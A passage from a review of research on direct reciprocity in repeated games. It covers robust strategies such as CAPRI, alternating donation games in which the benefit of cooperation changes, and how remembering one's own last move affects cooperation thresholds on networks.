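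A friendly rival is robust, in Stewart and Plotkin's sense, in a population of any size, whereas a complier is robust only if its slope is large enough. In Murase and Baek's simulations, CAPRI displaced other strategies over a wide range of benefits, population sizes and error rates. The simulations did not include discounting, under which a player who cooperates in the first round cannot rule out being outscored.

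### Taking turns

Many exchanges of favours are not simultaneous. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) study players who move one after the other. For a donation game with fixed payoffs and no errors, their analysis gives the 2013 conditions for a Nash-type plan. Park and colleagues had already obtained the same result for alternating moves.

The conditions change when the players' moves affect the benefit of cooperation. In the model of Sun and colleagues, the benefit is high after mutual cooperation and drops after a recent defection. If the drop is at least the cost c of cooperating, every agreeable plan sustains cooperation in equilibrium, including AllC. A player who always defects against AllC saves c in each round but loses at least c in benefit, and so gains nothing.

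In simulations with 50 players, a cost of 1 and a benefit that could change between 2 and 1.5, cooperation reached 48%. It was 28% with the benefit fixed at 2 and 13% with it fixed at 1.5. When the benefit could change, taking turns usually reduced cooperation compared with simultaneous moves. The exceptions were cases in which the latest move affected the benefit more than the previous move did.

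### Remembering one's own move

A WSLS player needs to remember both her own last move and her opponent's, whereas a TFT player needs only the opponent's. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* compares strategies that use a player's own last move with strategies that don't, in populations where players meet only their neighbours on a network. It compares them by the smallest b/c at which cooperators make up more than half of the population when selection is weak.

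On a network where cooperation in a single-round game needs b/c above 10, the threshold falls to 3.4 in endless games without errors if players choose among deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. It falls to 1.9 if their strategies can also depend on their own last move. Simulations on two types of network confirmed the thresholds.

With any errors, deterministic players who look only at the opponent's last move get no benefit from repetition, and the threshold returns to 10. Deterministic players who also remember their own move keep some of the benefit while errors are rare, but at higher error rates repetition makes cooperation harder for them than it would be in a single round. Remembering one's own move therefore helps sustain cooperation when errors are rare and another round is likely, but responding only to the opponent works better when errors are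 frequent or games are short.

The same holds for longer memories. In endless games without errors, each additional round of memory lowers the threshold. When games are likely to end soon, players have too little history to use, so one round of memory can do better than two or three.
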